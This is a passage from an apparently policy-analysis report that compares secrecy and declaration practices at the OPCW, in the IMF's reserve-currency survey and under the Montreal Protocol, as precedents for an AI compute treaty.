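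The negotiators also had the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. Its standard agreement barred it from passing on what it learned to any other state. Greco found that the agency had kept secrets well, with few cases of alleged misconduct by staff. By 1991, however, calls for it to be more open were growing, and he took its experience as a warning that too much secrecy could weaken confidence in an arms control treaty.

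Letting every party read declarations has not made them reliable. Syria joined the convention in 2013. OPCW (2024) reports that by the end of 2023 Syria had amended its initial declaration 19 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and a substantial quantity of munitions. The amendments came out of years of consultations with the secretariat, yet only four of the 24 issues the secretariat had raised were resolved. This experience supports giving a compute treaty's staff the power to question a declaration, whether or not other governments can read it.

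### Adding up a country's chemical industry

The convention's rules for civilian industry are a closer model for compute than its rules for weapons, because industrial chemicals, like compute, are dual-use goods that companies own. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical warfare agents and closely related chemicals with few peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more commercial uses.

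For each Schedule 2 chemical, a government declares what Tanzman and Kellman call aggregate national data. These are the national totals produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with imports and exports broken down by trading partner. The government must submit its first declaration within 30 days of joining the convention, and later ones within 90 days of the end of each year. The rules for Schedule 3 are very similar.

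The convention requires declarations for individual plants as well as national totals, which alone would hide most companies from other governments. The declarations are most detailed for the most dangerous chemicals. For a Schedule 2 plant, a state has to give the owner, location, production capacity and quantities. The amount that triggers this duty depends on the chemical and can be as low as 1 kilogram a year. For a Schedule 3 plant, the state has to give only the name, location and main activities. For plants that make other organic chemicals, it declares output only as a range.

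The public sees only world totals. According to the OPCW's report, 59 states traded about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals in 2023, and 124 states traded about 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. The report does not break these amounts down by state, and with so many states contributing, it would be hard to work out any one state's trade by subtraction.

The secretariat can cross-check declarations of trade, but not of production, because the exporter and the importer each declare the same shipment. Of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold that states declared for 2023, 567, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies between the two declarations. Of the 102 states that submitted annual declarations of past activities in 2024, 26 missed the deadline. Tanzman and Kellman warned in 2000 that signs of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise" if many states filed late or inaccurate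 declarations.

A compute treaty could ask states to declare their imports and exports of AI chips in the same way. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records for servers suggests that comparing these declarations would sometimes reveal smuggling. But after more than 25 years of practice, importers' and exporters' declarations still disagree for most large chemical transfers. A mismatch in chip declarations would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but would prove very little on its own.

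### The possessor without a name

Eight states have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW. Its annual reports name Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United States, and call the eighth "a State Party". According to a footnote, this state asked the organisation to treat its name as highly protected information. Parties to the convention routinely receive stockpile declarations, so the other members' governments could presumably identify it.

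Outsiders also worked out which state it was. IDSA (2007), an Indian defence institute, suggested that it was possibly South Korea. In *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific*, Forman and Kelle (2022), who both used to work at the OPCW, describe this as widely understood and mention media reports that the South Korean military had built and run a plant to destroy chemical munitions. The OPCW itself helped outsiders by announcing the unnamed state's progress. Its report for 2008 records that "a State Party" finished destroying its weapons that year. The OPCW has never stopped using this wording, which still appears in its report for 2024.

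The size of the stockpile is a better test for a compute treaty, since a compute declaration would contain the same kind of fact. OPCW (2023) gives the combined total for all eight states as 72,304 tonnes. The two largest possessors' figures are also public, so an analyst can try to find South Korea's share by subtraction.

The total covers two categories of weapons. Category 1 consists mainly of recognised warfare agents such as sarin, VX and mustard, and Category 2 of less dangerous agents and ingredients. A third category, of items such as unfilled munitions, is counted by the piece. The calculation has to use figures for the same category, and the Category 1 total is 70,493.640 tonnes. The American part of that was 27,769.831 tonnes, according to OPCW. An OPCW announcement put Russia's stockpile at 39,967 tonnes, and TASS, the Russian news agency, quotes the Director-General as saying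 that this was all Category 1. Subtracting both leaves about 2,757 tonnes for the unnamed state, Albania, India, Libya and Syria together. Iraq is not in this group because the total leaves out the remnants it declared.

Figures in an older document exclude Syria as well, because they run only to the end of October 2008, five years before Syria joined. By then, states had destroyed 29,069.890 tonnes of Category 1 weapons, which OPCW put at about 41.80 percent of the amount declared. The declared amount was therefore about 69,545 tonnes. Subtracting the American and Russian stockpiles leaves roughly 1,808 tonnes for the unnamed state, Albania, India and Libya combined.

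If South Korea is the unnamed state, it probably had no more than about 1,800 tonnes. This casts doubt on an outside estimate of 3,126 tonnes, cited by Forman and Kelle, though that estimate may have counted something different, such as the weight of whole munitions. An analyst would still need the tonnages for Albania, India and Libya to find the exact figure.

Small inconsistencies in the data can easily spoil the subtraction, as these attempts show.

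| Calculation, in tonnes | Remainder | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded figures from 2007: 70,000 − 40,000 − 27,000 | 3,000 | Rounding |
| Press figures from 2013: 71,196 − 44,000 − 31,500 | −4,304 | Mixed units |
| Both categories, less American and Russian Category 1 | 4,568 | Mixed categories |
| Category 1 only, latest total | 2,757 | Includes Syria |
| Category 1 only, total for October 2008 | about 1,808 | Later revisions |

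The rounded figures come from IDSA. Judging by the 71,316.201 tonnes in OPCW (2010), IDSA's total was about 1,300 tonnes too low. That error is more than half the size of the remainder an analyst is looking for.

The press figures come from an Associated Press story in the NZ Herald, and they seem to show two countries' combined stockpiles exceeding the world total. The story probably gave the world total in metric tonnes and the two national stockpiles in American short tons, which weigh 907 kilograms. Converting the national figures to metric tonnes leaves about 2,704 tonnes for all other countries.

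Mixing the categories is a harder mistake to notice, because the resulting estimate of 3,126 tonnes looks reasonable. The remainder of 4,568 tonnes includes 1,811 tonnes of Category 2 chemicals, and the unnamed state seems to have had almost none of those. The OPCW does not list it among the states whose Category 2 weapons were being destroyed in 2008.

Even the best calculation is uncertain. It subtracts a 2023 American figure and a 2017 Russian figure from a 2008 total, and states revise their declarations. The world total fell by about 120 tonnes between the OPCW's 2010 report and the 2013 press story, although every possessor was still a member. The United States amended its initial declaration six times in 2023, 26 years after joining. The OPCW's total also excludes a thickening agent that Russia declared, which Russia's 39,967 tonnes may include. If so, the remainder should be larger,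 but the thickener would have to weigh more than 1,300 tonnes for the remainder to be large enough to accommodate the outside estimate.

The OPCW also breaks its totals down by chemical, which helps analysts work out what individual countries held. United Nations (2018) records that 100.83 tonnes of thionyl chloride and 238.66 tonnes of tributylamine left Libya for destruction abroad. The OPCW's world totals for the two chemicals are 100.834 and 238.655 tonnes, so Libya must have owned essentially all of both. A compute treaty that published totals for each type of chip would have the same problem, because the total for a chip used mainly in one country would reveal much of that country's capacity.

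### What carries over to compute

South Korea's tonnage was fairly well hidden because its stockpile was small and three or four other states shared the remainder. At 1,808 tonnes, it would have been under 3 percent of the world's Category 1 weapons. If the largest holders of compute published their figures, states with little compute could keep theirs hidden in the same way. China could not, because it would account for a large part of what remained after subtracting the American figure.

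South Korea wanted to conceal that it had chemical weapons at all, and anonymity made this possible because most members had none. Anonymity would not work for a state with a lot of compute, because the United States and China are already known to have AI chips and the depositary has to name the states that ratify.

A more basic difference is that states declared chemical weapons they had promised to destroy, so the military value of the information fell as destruction went on. By July 2023, all the declared stockpiles had been destroyed. A compute declaration would describe an asset that the state was using and meant to enlarge, and annual declarations would show its rivals how fast it was growing. China's declarations would also show each year how well American export controls were working.

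AI compute grows so fast that old figures soon reveal little about current capacity, a protection that chemical weapons lacked. Drafters could therefore let only the secretariat see new declarations and open them to the other parties after two years. Governments could then compare the figures with their own intelligence, and the prospect of this might deter a state from lying. But governments might discover a false figure only after it had brought the treaty into force. Old figures would also show each state's past growth, which rivals could use to make a rough estimate of its current capacity.

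The convention's reason for sharing declarations applies only partly to a threshold. A party that keeps a tonne of sarin is breaking the convention, so the other parties need to know what it has declared. Before the compute treaty takes effect, a state breaks no rule by having a great deal of compute. The other parties need to know only that the ratifiers' combined share is correct at that stage, and under the Annex's rule of minimum information, as few people as possible would see individual figures. If the treaty went on to cap each party's compute, the parties would have a much stronger claim to see the declarations. The secretariat could therefore keep the figures secret until entry into force and then share them among the parties, although some governments might refuse to be bound by a total they could not check.

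Who sees the figures also depends on who can join the treaty. Almost any state can become a party to the chemical convention, and the same openness in a compute treaty would let a government with hardly any AI chips ratify and then read the American and Chinese figures. A foreign intelligence service could get them by recruiting one official in the least careful of perhaps 190 governments. Drafters could limit access to states above a certain size, but smaller states would probably object to being bound by a treaty whose figures only the large ones could see.

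China and the United States both deposited their ratifications of the convention on 25 April 1997, which is somewhat encouraging for a treaty on AI compute. The comparison is not very close, though, because China has not had to show the United States the size of a strategic asset under the convention. The United States declared the world's second-largest stockpile, but according to Forman and Kelle, China declared only that it had destroyed its former production facilities and that Japan had abandoned weapons on its territory.

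The convention's history also suggests a way to protect figures submitted before a treaty is in force. In July 1995, almost two years before the convention took effect, the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW adopted a draft of the confidentiality policy and applied it to its own work. Signatories of a compute treaty could set up a similar body to adopt secrecy rules before anyone submitted a figure. Unlike the chemical commission, which never had to protect stockpile declarations, this body would have to handle the most sensitive data from the start.

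## The IMF's reserve-currency survey: four staff see the figures and only world totals are published

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the world economy, asks governments which currencies they keep their reserves in. Its confidentiality rule is much stricter than the OPCW's. Only four employees see the answers for individual countries, and the IMF publishes only world totals. China has taken part since 2015, so the survey is a useful test of whether a major power will trust a small staff with a sensitive national figure.

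### What governments report

Foreign exchange reserves are deposits, bonds and other foreign assets that a central bank or finance ministry can draw on quickly, for example to pay for imports or support the currency. In the IMF's quarterly survey, Currency Composition of Official Foreign Exchange Reserves (COFER), each reporter states how much it holds in US dollars, euros, renminbi, yen, sterling, Australian dollars, Canadian dollars and Swiss francs, and in all other currencies combined. The collection dates back to the 1960s and had 120 reporting countries in 2001 and 145 in early 2012 (Köhler, *The Currency Composition of Official Foreign Exchange Reserves*). There were 149 reporters in November 2025 (Kwende and Nephew 2025, *Improving the Analytical Usefulness of the IMF’s COFER Data*) and 147 by August 2026 (IMF, *Currency Composition of Official Foreign Exchange Reserves (COFER)*).

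Most of them report voluntarily. Only governments that have joined the Special Data Dissemination Standard Plus, the IMF's strictest code on publishing economic data, have to take part in COFER, and they must let the IMF disclose that they do.

Some countries publish the currency mix of their reserves and others regard it as a national secret, as the currency analyst Marc Chandler noted in *Marc to Market* (2015). A central bank that plans to sell a lot of dollars would rather finish before traders notice, because they could push the price down first. The mix can also look like a political statement, especially when a rival of the United States moves out of dollars. China long kept its mix secret, according to Caixin Global's *China Opens Up About Its Forex Reserves* (2019). In July 2019 it disclosed that dollars had made up 58 percent of its reserves at the end of 2014. A year later, it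 gave the same share for the end of 2015, as Zhou reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

This habit of publishing after about five years suggests that China could also accept delayed disclosure of its compute, but probably not a delay as short as the two years that would suit a treaty. If compute kept growing at its recent pace, a five-year-old figure would be less than 1 percent of the current one.

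In COFER, only the currency mix of each country's reserves is secret. The total size of those reserves is generally known, because another IMF database, International Liquidity, covers nearly 100 percent of the world's reserves. The IMF therefore knows roughly how much the survey is missing when a country does not report. Administrators of a compute treaty would start without that knowledge, because states would want to hide their totals.

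### Four readers

The four employees see country data "on a need-to-know basis", according to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Köhler describes COFER as one of the IMF's most strictly confidential databases and says that other departments receive only aggregates. An economist in another department who is analysing China's currency policy therefore cannot look up China's survey response.

The IMF's general rules add to this protection. According to *The Fund's Framework for the Treatment of Confidential Information*, confidential documents that the IMF receives become part of its archives, which are legally immune from disclosure. Neither staff nor the executive directors, who represent the member governments, may pass confidential information to third parties without authorisation. A compute secretariat would need similar immunity. Otherwise a court in its host country might order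 it to hand over a declaration, perhaps in a lawsuit between two cloud companies.

The IMF has been slow to let even a few more people see countries' confidential figures. In January 2013 its statisticians proposed wider access to COFER and two related surveys, but members of the committee that advises on these statistics voiced concerns. An IMF paper later that year described progress as "step-by-step". The statisticians went ahead first with a related survey, SEFER, which covers the securities that countries hold as reserves. Five employees could see its country data, and the IMF planned to admit up to six more, two from each of three departments that study risks to the world economy.

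The IMF asked 127 economies for consent to let more people see their reserve data. By September 2015, 27 had replied, according to the IMF's *Update on Reserve-Related Initiatives* (2015). Of these, 22 agreed to share past and future data, one agreed to share only future data, and four refused. The replies suggest that many governments do not mind a few extra readers, though 100 had not answered. The IMF had promised that the new readers would not see data already submitted under a pledge of secrecy unless the supplier agreed. A compute treaty could make the same promise, so that a state would know when it declared its figure how many people could ever read it without its consent.

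The four-person rule prevents economists from using the country data, so Hiro Ito and Robert McCauley assembled their own dataset of individual central banks' reserves, which Kwende and Nephew say covers 63 to 73 countries. The dataset makes it easier to estimate the remaining countries' holdings by subtracting the known holdings from the published world totals.

### China's entry and the list of names

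Until 2015 the IMF published COFER totals for the world, for advanced economies, and for emerging and developing economies, but did not say who reported. On 30 September 2015 it published a list of participants for the first time. Of the 146 reporters, 96 had agreed to be named, including China, which had just joined. The IMF intended the list to help readers judge the quality of the data, and publishing it also met the terms of the new data standard.

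In the same release, the IMF stopped publishing separate totals for the two groups of economies. It explained in a committee paper a month later that it did this to avoid residual disclosure. Naming the participants had made it easier to infer a single country's holdings from the subtotals. If the emerging economies' holdings jumped in one quarter, a reader who knew from the list that China had just joined the survey could have attributed most of the jump to China. The IMF did not name any particular country as the reason for the change.

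Chandler had seen no explanation for the change when he wrote the next day, but he noticed that it made China's allocation harder to work out, though he still tried. At the time, the IMF divided world reserves into "allocated" and "unallocated" parts, depending on whether it knew their currencies. Between the first and second quarters of 2015, the unallocated part fell by $580.2 billion and the allocated part rose by $604.8 billion. Allowing for exchange rates, he concluded that China had reported about $550 billion of its $3.69 trillion in reserves, or 15 percent.

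He checked this estimate against the rise in reporting countries' dollar holdings, which was $363 billion. If China held the global average of 63.75 percent in dollars, the rise implied that it had reported about $567 billion in reserves, close to his first estimate.

Chandler also used the currency totals to infer, tentatively, that China held a smaller-than-average share of its reserves in euros and a larger-than-average share in sterling. Reported euro holdings rose by $105 billion, but $49 billion of that came from the euro's appreciation. The remaining $56 billion was about a tenth of what China seemed to have reported, while euros made up a fifth of all allocated reserves.

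China's later disclosures can be used to test this kind of inference. If every extra dollar in the totals had come from China, dollars would have been 66 percent of the $550 billion. The actual dollar share of all China's reserves was 58 percent at the end of both 2014 and 2015. The difference may be because other countries bought dollars in the same quarter, or because the part China reported had an unusual mix of currencies. An outsider using only world totals could still have estimated China's dollar share to within about 8 percentage points, four years before China disclosed it.

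The IMF left the old subtotals for 2000 to early 2015 on its website for another ten years, then removed them in December 2025 when it revised the whole series. Kwende and Nephew report that staff had reconsidered publishing the breakdown and decided against it, again to protect individual countries. The removal can't have done much to protect them from anyone who had already downloaded the data. A treaty body would do better to decide which subtotals are safe before it publishes any.

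### What partial reporting did to the totals

China at first reported only part of its reserves. The IMF called this a "representative portfolio on a partial basis" and said China would reach full coverage within two to three years, according to Business Standard's *China begins disclosing reserves portfolio to IMF* (2015). The rest of China's reserves meanwhile stayed in the unallocated part. The share of world reserves held by countries whose currency mix the IMF lacked fell from 46.8 percent at the end of 2013 to about 6 percent by mid-2019.

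Chandler read the gradual start as Chinese diplomacy, a way to accept an international practice while giving up as little secrecy as possible. The gradual start also suited the IMF. Kwende and Nephew write that before 2018 staff were still phasing in data from countries with large and growing reserves, to prevent residual disclosure. In those years the published dollar share could change because more of a large country's portfolio had entered the figures, even if no central bank had bought or sold anything.

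Economists can work with partial figures, but a treaty threshold could not be based on them. In the invented world of 100 units, suppose A and B ratify with 55 and 20 units, but A at first declares only 15 percent of its compute. The ratifiers then appear to hold 28 percent of the world's compute instead of 75, and the treaty does not start. Its start date would depend on how quickly A declared the rest.

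A partial declaration of compute would also be harder to recognise. Everyone could see that China had reported only part of its reserves, because the $3.69 trillion total was public. If a state declared 15 percent of its chips and called that the total, the secretariat would need its own estimate to tell that anything was missing.

### Replacing the missing answers with estimates

The unallocated part contained all the reserves of countries that did not report, plus any difference between the total a reporting country gave COFER and its total in the International Liquidity database. If a country reported $90 million to COFER and the other database showed $100 million, staff added $10 million to the unallocated part. If the figures were reversed, they added minus $10 million. Negative entries were surprisingly common, according to Kwende and Nephew, because the other database often carried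 forward old totals for countries that were late. The COFER team sometimes had a newer figure but could not use it to correct the other database, because that would have revealed a confidential answer.

In December 2025 the IMF dropped the unallocated category, which had shrunk to $919.3 billion, or 7.1 percent of world reserves. It now estimates the currency breakdown of reserves for every country that does not report one.

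Staff first estimate the missing country's total reserves, usually from the International Liquidity database. They then look for similar countries among the reporters. The 27 that issue a major reserve currency, including the members of the euro area, form a separate group because they do not hold their own currency as foreign reserves. An algorithm sorts the other reporters into six groups, according to whether each holds a larger or smaller share than the world average in dollars, in euros and in all other currencies. One group, for example, is above average in euros and below average in both dollars and other currencies. Finally, staff take the simple average of the currency shares in the group that the missing country most resembles and apply it to that country's total.

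For a country that has never reported, staff choose the group themselves, based on its trade, financial ties and geopolitical relationships. A country that used to report needs more careful handling, because a sudden change in the totals could reveal the last figures it submitted.

| Country that stops reporting | First four quarters | From the fifth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Holds under 2 percent of world reserves | Its last reported mix | Average of its group, leaving out its own last mix |
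| Holds 2 percent or more | Its last reported mix | Average of its group, including its own last mix |
| Holds 2 percent or more, with an unusual mix | Its last reported mix | A blend that moves slowly towards the group average |

The blend in the last row follows a simple formula. If s is the share of some currency that staff assume for the country in a given quarter, and g is the average share in the rest of its group, then

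sₜ = 0.8 · sₜ₋₁ + 0.2 · gₜ

Suppose a large holder stops reporting after a survey in which it held 80 percent of its reserves in dollars, and its group averages 60 percent. Staff assume 80 percent for a year, then lower the estimate each quarter, first to 76 percent, then to 72.8, reaching about 68 percent at the end of the second year. The published totals move too gradually for a reader to notice that the holder has stopped reporting.

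Under the old system, a large country that stopped reporting could have revealed which currencies it held. If it had $300 billion in reserves, the unallocated part would rise by $300 billion, and an analyst could look up which country had reserves of that size. The fall in each currency's total would then show how much of it the country had held. To prevent this, staff used to smooth large countries in and out of the data statistically, but this sometimes hid real trends or created false ones. The new estimates make much of that smoothing unnecessary. The IMF now also publishes what share of reserves it has estimated, so a jump in that share might still reveal that a large country had stopped reporting, but not which currencies it held.

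The method would be less reliable for compute. A secretariat would have to guess how much compute a country has, and similar countries would be a poor guide because a single large campus can multiply a small state's capacity.

A modest change in the estimation method could decide whether a treaty takes effect. For the second quarter of 2025, the new method raised the dollar's share of world reserves from 56.32 to 57.12 percent and lowered the euro's from 21.13 to 20.12, although the answers from reporting countries were the same. If a treaty had required a euro share of 21 percent, it would have taken effect under the old method but not under the new one. Drafters would therefore need to fix the method in advance. They also could not leave judgements about "geopolitical relationships" to the staff, because a government on the losing side would attack those judgements as political.

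### From a survey to a threshold

COFER is evidence that China will give secret figures to a few international officials, even in an organisation based in Washington. But the IMF had been collecting such figures for about half a century before China joined the survey, and China seems to have wanted something in return. It was then trying to get the renminbi into the basket of major currencies that the IMF uses to value the special drawing right (SDR), a reserve asset it creates. Edwin Truman, a former US Treasury official, said that China's new openness could help its case. The IMF's board admitted the renminbi two months later. A compute treaty would presumably also have to offer China something it wants, and a new secretariat would not have the IMF's long record.

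The survey is much weaker evidence of how the United States would behave. American reserves by definition contain no dollars, the world's main reserve currency, so the United States has little to reveal in the survey, but it would have the largest compute figure of any state in a compute treaty.

COFER reporters are also under little pressure to lie. No state takes on a legal obligation because a COFER total reaches some level. The totals have one official use, which is to help set the weights of currencies in the SDR basket. Under the formula described in IMF (2015), exports determine half of a currency's weight and three equally weighted financial measures determine the other half. One of those measures is official reserves held in the currency, so reserves determine a sixth of the weight. False reports that shifted a currency's share of reserves by 3 percentage points would change its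 weight by half a percentage point. The change would last about five years, the period IMF (2022) proposed for the present basket. Governments might care about that for prestige, but they would gain much less from it than from delaying a treaty that would bind their own AI industry.

Nobody outside the IMF can audit the world totals. The four employees can compare a country's total reserves with other databases, but they may have little to check its currency mix against unless the country publishes it. Honest mistakes are fairly likely. In a survey by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, almost 60 percent of the staff who responded said data problems had affected their work on the main country they covered. That survey was about economic data in general, much of which the public can see and criticise. Without that scrutiny, errors in a secret declaration would probably last longer.

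A state can also lower its reported figure without lying by holding assets that the definition excludes. COFER counts official reserves but not the foreign assets of state-owned banks or public pension funds. Brad Setser and Alex Etra point out in *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that China's state banks now hold almost as many foreign assets as its central bank, most of them apparently in dollars. Japan's government pension fund has $986 billion abroad, against about $1.1 trillion in official reserves. If a compute treaty counted only chips that a state's own companies held at home, a government that wanted a smaller figure could have those companies rent capacity abroad and still make an accurate declaration.

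A world total also reveals more about a country that accounts for much of it. China held nearly a third of world reserves in 2015, which allowed Chandler to estimate how much it had reported. An earlier IMF committee paper explained that the IMF could not produce useful regional totals from SEFER, even for its own economists, because a few large reporters dominated some regions and the totals would have revealed their data. Compute is even more concentrated, so a world total would protect its largest contributor about as poorly as one of those regional totals.

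A compute treaty could copy the four-person rule without publishing any total. It would then need some other check on the staff, since one mistaken or dishonest employee could wrongly bring the treaty into force or keep it from taking effect. The largest ratifiers might each appoint an auditor, sworn to secrecy, to examine the declarations and the sum. But the American and Chinese auditors would then each see the other country's figure. Using auditors from small states that both sides trusted would avoid this, though a few more people would see the figures.

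## The Montreal Protocol: a consumption threshold built partly on commercially secret data

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Whether it took effect depended on national figures, and some of the states and companies behind those figures wanted the details kept secret. Neither the OPCW's declarations nor the IMF's survey had decided whether a treaty took effect. The protocol limited five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, and three halons, which put out fires. It defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports, minus exports.

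UNEP's *Article 16* set 1 January 1989 as the treaty's starting date, provided that at least eleven states or regional organisations, representing "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption" of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it by then. Otherwise, the treaty would start 90 days after these conditions were met. The article did not specify who should estimate 1986 consumption, or how.

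### What "estimated" allowed

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the interim secretariat, took on the job. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988) records that government experts met in Nairobi in March 1988 to settle the method. Each government would report its 1986 production, imports and exports in tonnes. A government worried about secrecy could give a single total for its CFCs and another for its halons. UNEP would treat the reported figures "as being accurate". The experts also accepted world production as a stand-in for world consumption, since one country's exports are another's imports.

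The experts counted plain tonnes instead of weighting each chemical by the damage it does. This mattered because a tonne of the most damaging halon destroys ten times as much ozone as a tonne of the most common CFCs. Halons made up 2.5 percent of the tonnage that parties later reported for 1986, but weighting would have raised their share to about 15 percent, and a country that used a lot of halons would have counted for more. Article 16 allowed either method, so a compute treaty should probably name its unit in the text.

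By the time seven states with about 38 percent of world consumption had ratified, UNEP's *Harmonization of data on production, imports and exports of substances* (1988) still did not list the Soviet Union, East Germany or China among the countries that had reported data. Britain, West Germany and Spain had told UNEP that their figures would appear only in a joint total for the European Economic Community (EEC), the twelve-member forerunner of the European Union.

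In May and June 1988, UNEP wrote to the governments that had not reported, enclosing its own estimate of what each had consumed. If a government did not object by 30 August, UNEP would treat the estimate as correct. By the end of the year 70 countries and the EEC had reported, and UNEP put the world total at about 1,140,000 tonnes, according to its *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989). The word "estimated" in the article gave UNEP good grounds for using its own figures. If the article had specified reported consumption, missing reports could have cast doubt on any total.

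A compute treaty could copy the letter, which produces a figure for a country outside the treaty without asking it to declare anything. But China would reveal information by replying that an estimate was too high, and a government that liked a wrong estimate could stay silent. UNEP also had to estimate fairly little. In May 1990 its own estimates still made up about 75,000 tonnes, or 6 percent of world consumption, according to UNEP's *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption* (1990). They covered 21 countries outside the treaty, including China, and none had objected.

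### Who certified the result

UNEP calculated the ratifiers' share of world consumption, and the UN Secretary-General was the depositary. In October 1988 a group of lawyers in The Hague drafted a letter from UNEP to the Secretary-General, which appears in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988). The letter states that the ratifiers account for more than two-thirds of world consumption "as assessed by the UNEP Secretariat" from data that governments had supplied. Its annex lists names and dates of signature and ratification, but not consumption. The depositary would therefore have received UNEP's conclusion without the national figures behind it, an arrangement that would also suit a compute treaty.

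The lawyers wrote this before enough states had ratified. They expected the conditions to be met, partly because an EEC official had sent UNEP assurances that day. In mid-December, the 15 countries that had ratified accounted for more than half of world consumption but less than two-thirds. Eight European countries and the EEC told the UN on 16 December that they had ratified too, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals*. A UNEP official told the newspaper that the share was "certainly well above two-thirds". By the end of the month, 29 countries and the EEC had ratified, and together they accounted for 83 percent of world consumption.

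So the bloc that put the treaty over its threshold had also reported its consumption jointly. If West Germany had ratified without Britain or Spain, UNEP could not have told from the joint figure how much consumption to credit to West Germany, and would have needed another estimate.

It is unclear how anyone checked the sum. UNEP's account of the entry into force gives the world total and the 83 percent, but doesn't show the addition or mention an outside audit. UNEP had drawn up percentages for every country and asked the October meeting to recommend using them. The meeting's report says an official presented the latest world total, but it records no formal approval of the national percentages. These documents also don't show whether the Secretary-General's staff asked for the underlying numbers.

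### The accountants' survey

Chemical companies were pooling secret figures well before the treaty. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, had the accountants Alexander Grant & Company collect data on the two main chemicals, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Each company sent its questionnaire directly to the accountants, who published only combined totals, so rivals could contribute without showing one another their sales. The association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 companies from North America, western Europe, Japan and Australia. It divides their sales by use and hemisphere, but not by country.

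The companies also estimated their own probable errors. The accountants combined these by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gave a margin of about 1 percent on all production since 1931. That method assumes that the companies' errors are unrelated to one another. The accountants wrote that they had made "no attempt to independently verify" the answers.

Missing producers were a bigger problem, because no Soviet, East European or Chinese company took part. Published Soviet figures for 1968 to 1975 showed growth of 18 percent a year, so the compilers assumed this growth rate had continued. They set the rest of eastern Europe at 15 percent of the Soviet figure and China at zero, although China was known to make both chemicals. The guesses for the Soviet Union and eastern Europe came to about 16 percent of the 1981 world total.

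Scientists needed the survey to work out how long CFCs last in the atmosphere by comparing the amounts released with the amounts measured in the air. In the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981* (1982), the chemical company Du Pont converted the accountants' totals into yearly emissions, assuming for example that aerosols release their gas about six months after production. The association submitted the accountants' figures to UNEP's committee on the ozone layer. Outsiders could not check any company's return, but they could sometimes test the survey's categories. The survey attributed 72 million pounds of American CFC-12 to sealed refrigeration in 1976, while a Rand Corporation study found only 6 million in household refrigerators and freezers. The association accepted that its category was too broad and changed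 its calculation.

The survey was much less useful for working out the threshold. It had no national figures, and the two chemicals made up only 73 percent of the consumption that parties later reported for 1986. UNEP based its estimates for countries that did not report on "available data" that it did not identify, so it may have used the survey for some of them. At the Nairobi meeting, one expert complained that unofficial sources gave contradictory figures for the expert's own country.

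American cloud companies could use accountants in the same way to give Washington or a treaty body a combined total without showing it their separate holdings. But with only five main contributors, subtracting known holdings from the total would reveal far more than it could among twenty chemical companies.

### Which figures were secret

Governments argued at length about confidentiality, mostly over the annual reports that would follow once the treaty was in force. The Nairobi experts noted that UNEP needed only each country's combined consumption for the threshold, so secrecy was not a major problem. In its draft for the October meeting, UNEP went further and said that a country's percentage of world consumption was not confidential. Companies wanted to hide how much of each chemical they made. In a compute treaty, the national total is itself the secret, so the ozone treaty is a weaker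 precedent than it first appears.

At The Hague, some delegates proposed that governments report every chemical separately to the secretariat, which would pass on only combined figures for each country. The secretariat would have had no power to question the data. Others thought this was still too risky, and the meeting considered replacing UNEP with a private audit firm, accepting certificates from national auditors, or letting a government report only totals if it agreed to a possible outside audit. A European delegate said that most EEC members intended to report one joint figure, certified by independent auditors if necessary. Several delegations replied that each of those states was itself a party and seemed to owe its own report.

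The parties compromised in 1989 with UNEP's *Decision I/11*, under which each party must report every chemical separately but can require the secretariat to keep the data confidential. The secretariat must combine several parties' figures so that no confidential number shows, and it publishes each chemical's total across all parties. This is looser than the IMF's secretariat-only access, because another party can apply to see the confidential data if it promises in writing not to disclose them.

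The treaty's limits apply to weighted totals, which offer some protection of their own. For each of the two groups, CFCs and halons, a country's calculated level is

L = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

where q is the tonnage of a chemical and w its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The three halons have weights of 3, 6 and 10. If a country with a single halon factory reports a production level of 6,000, the factory may have made 2,000 tonnes of the first, 600 tonnes of the third, or some mixture. A competitor cannot tell which. The CFC weights run only from 0.6 to 1, and the two main chemicals both have a weight of 1, so a CFC level gives away the tonnage almost exactly.

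H100-equivalents work the same way. A million of them could be a million H100s or about 435,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips. A total in this unit might hide how much of China's compute runs on Nvidia rather than Chinese chips, but it would still reveal the country's total capacity.

### Recovering Japan's output

Combining several countries' figures does not always hide them. UNEP's 1990 data report gives each region's consumption, imports and exports of each chemical. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so a reader can work out each region's production. Among the Asian and Pacific countries in these tables, only Japan was on UNEP's list of producers, so its output in 1986 was as follows.

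| Tonnes, Asia and Pacific | Consumption | Imports | Exports | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 29,714 | 2,548 | 4,703 | 31,869 |
| CFC-12 | 41,498 | 4,997 | 3,345 | 39,846 |
| CFC-113 | 63,533 | 13,268 | 7,284 | 57,549 |

The same calculation for every region gives results that add up, to the tonne, to UNEP's separate figures for the CFC-12 and CFC-113 production that parties reported. Japan may never have asked for secrecy, and the calculation revealed no single firm's figure because several Japanese companies shared the output. But if the secretariat had promised to protect Japan's data, publishing the table would have broken that promise, even though the table listed no country's production.

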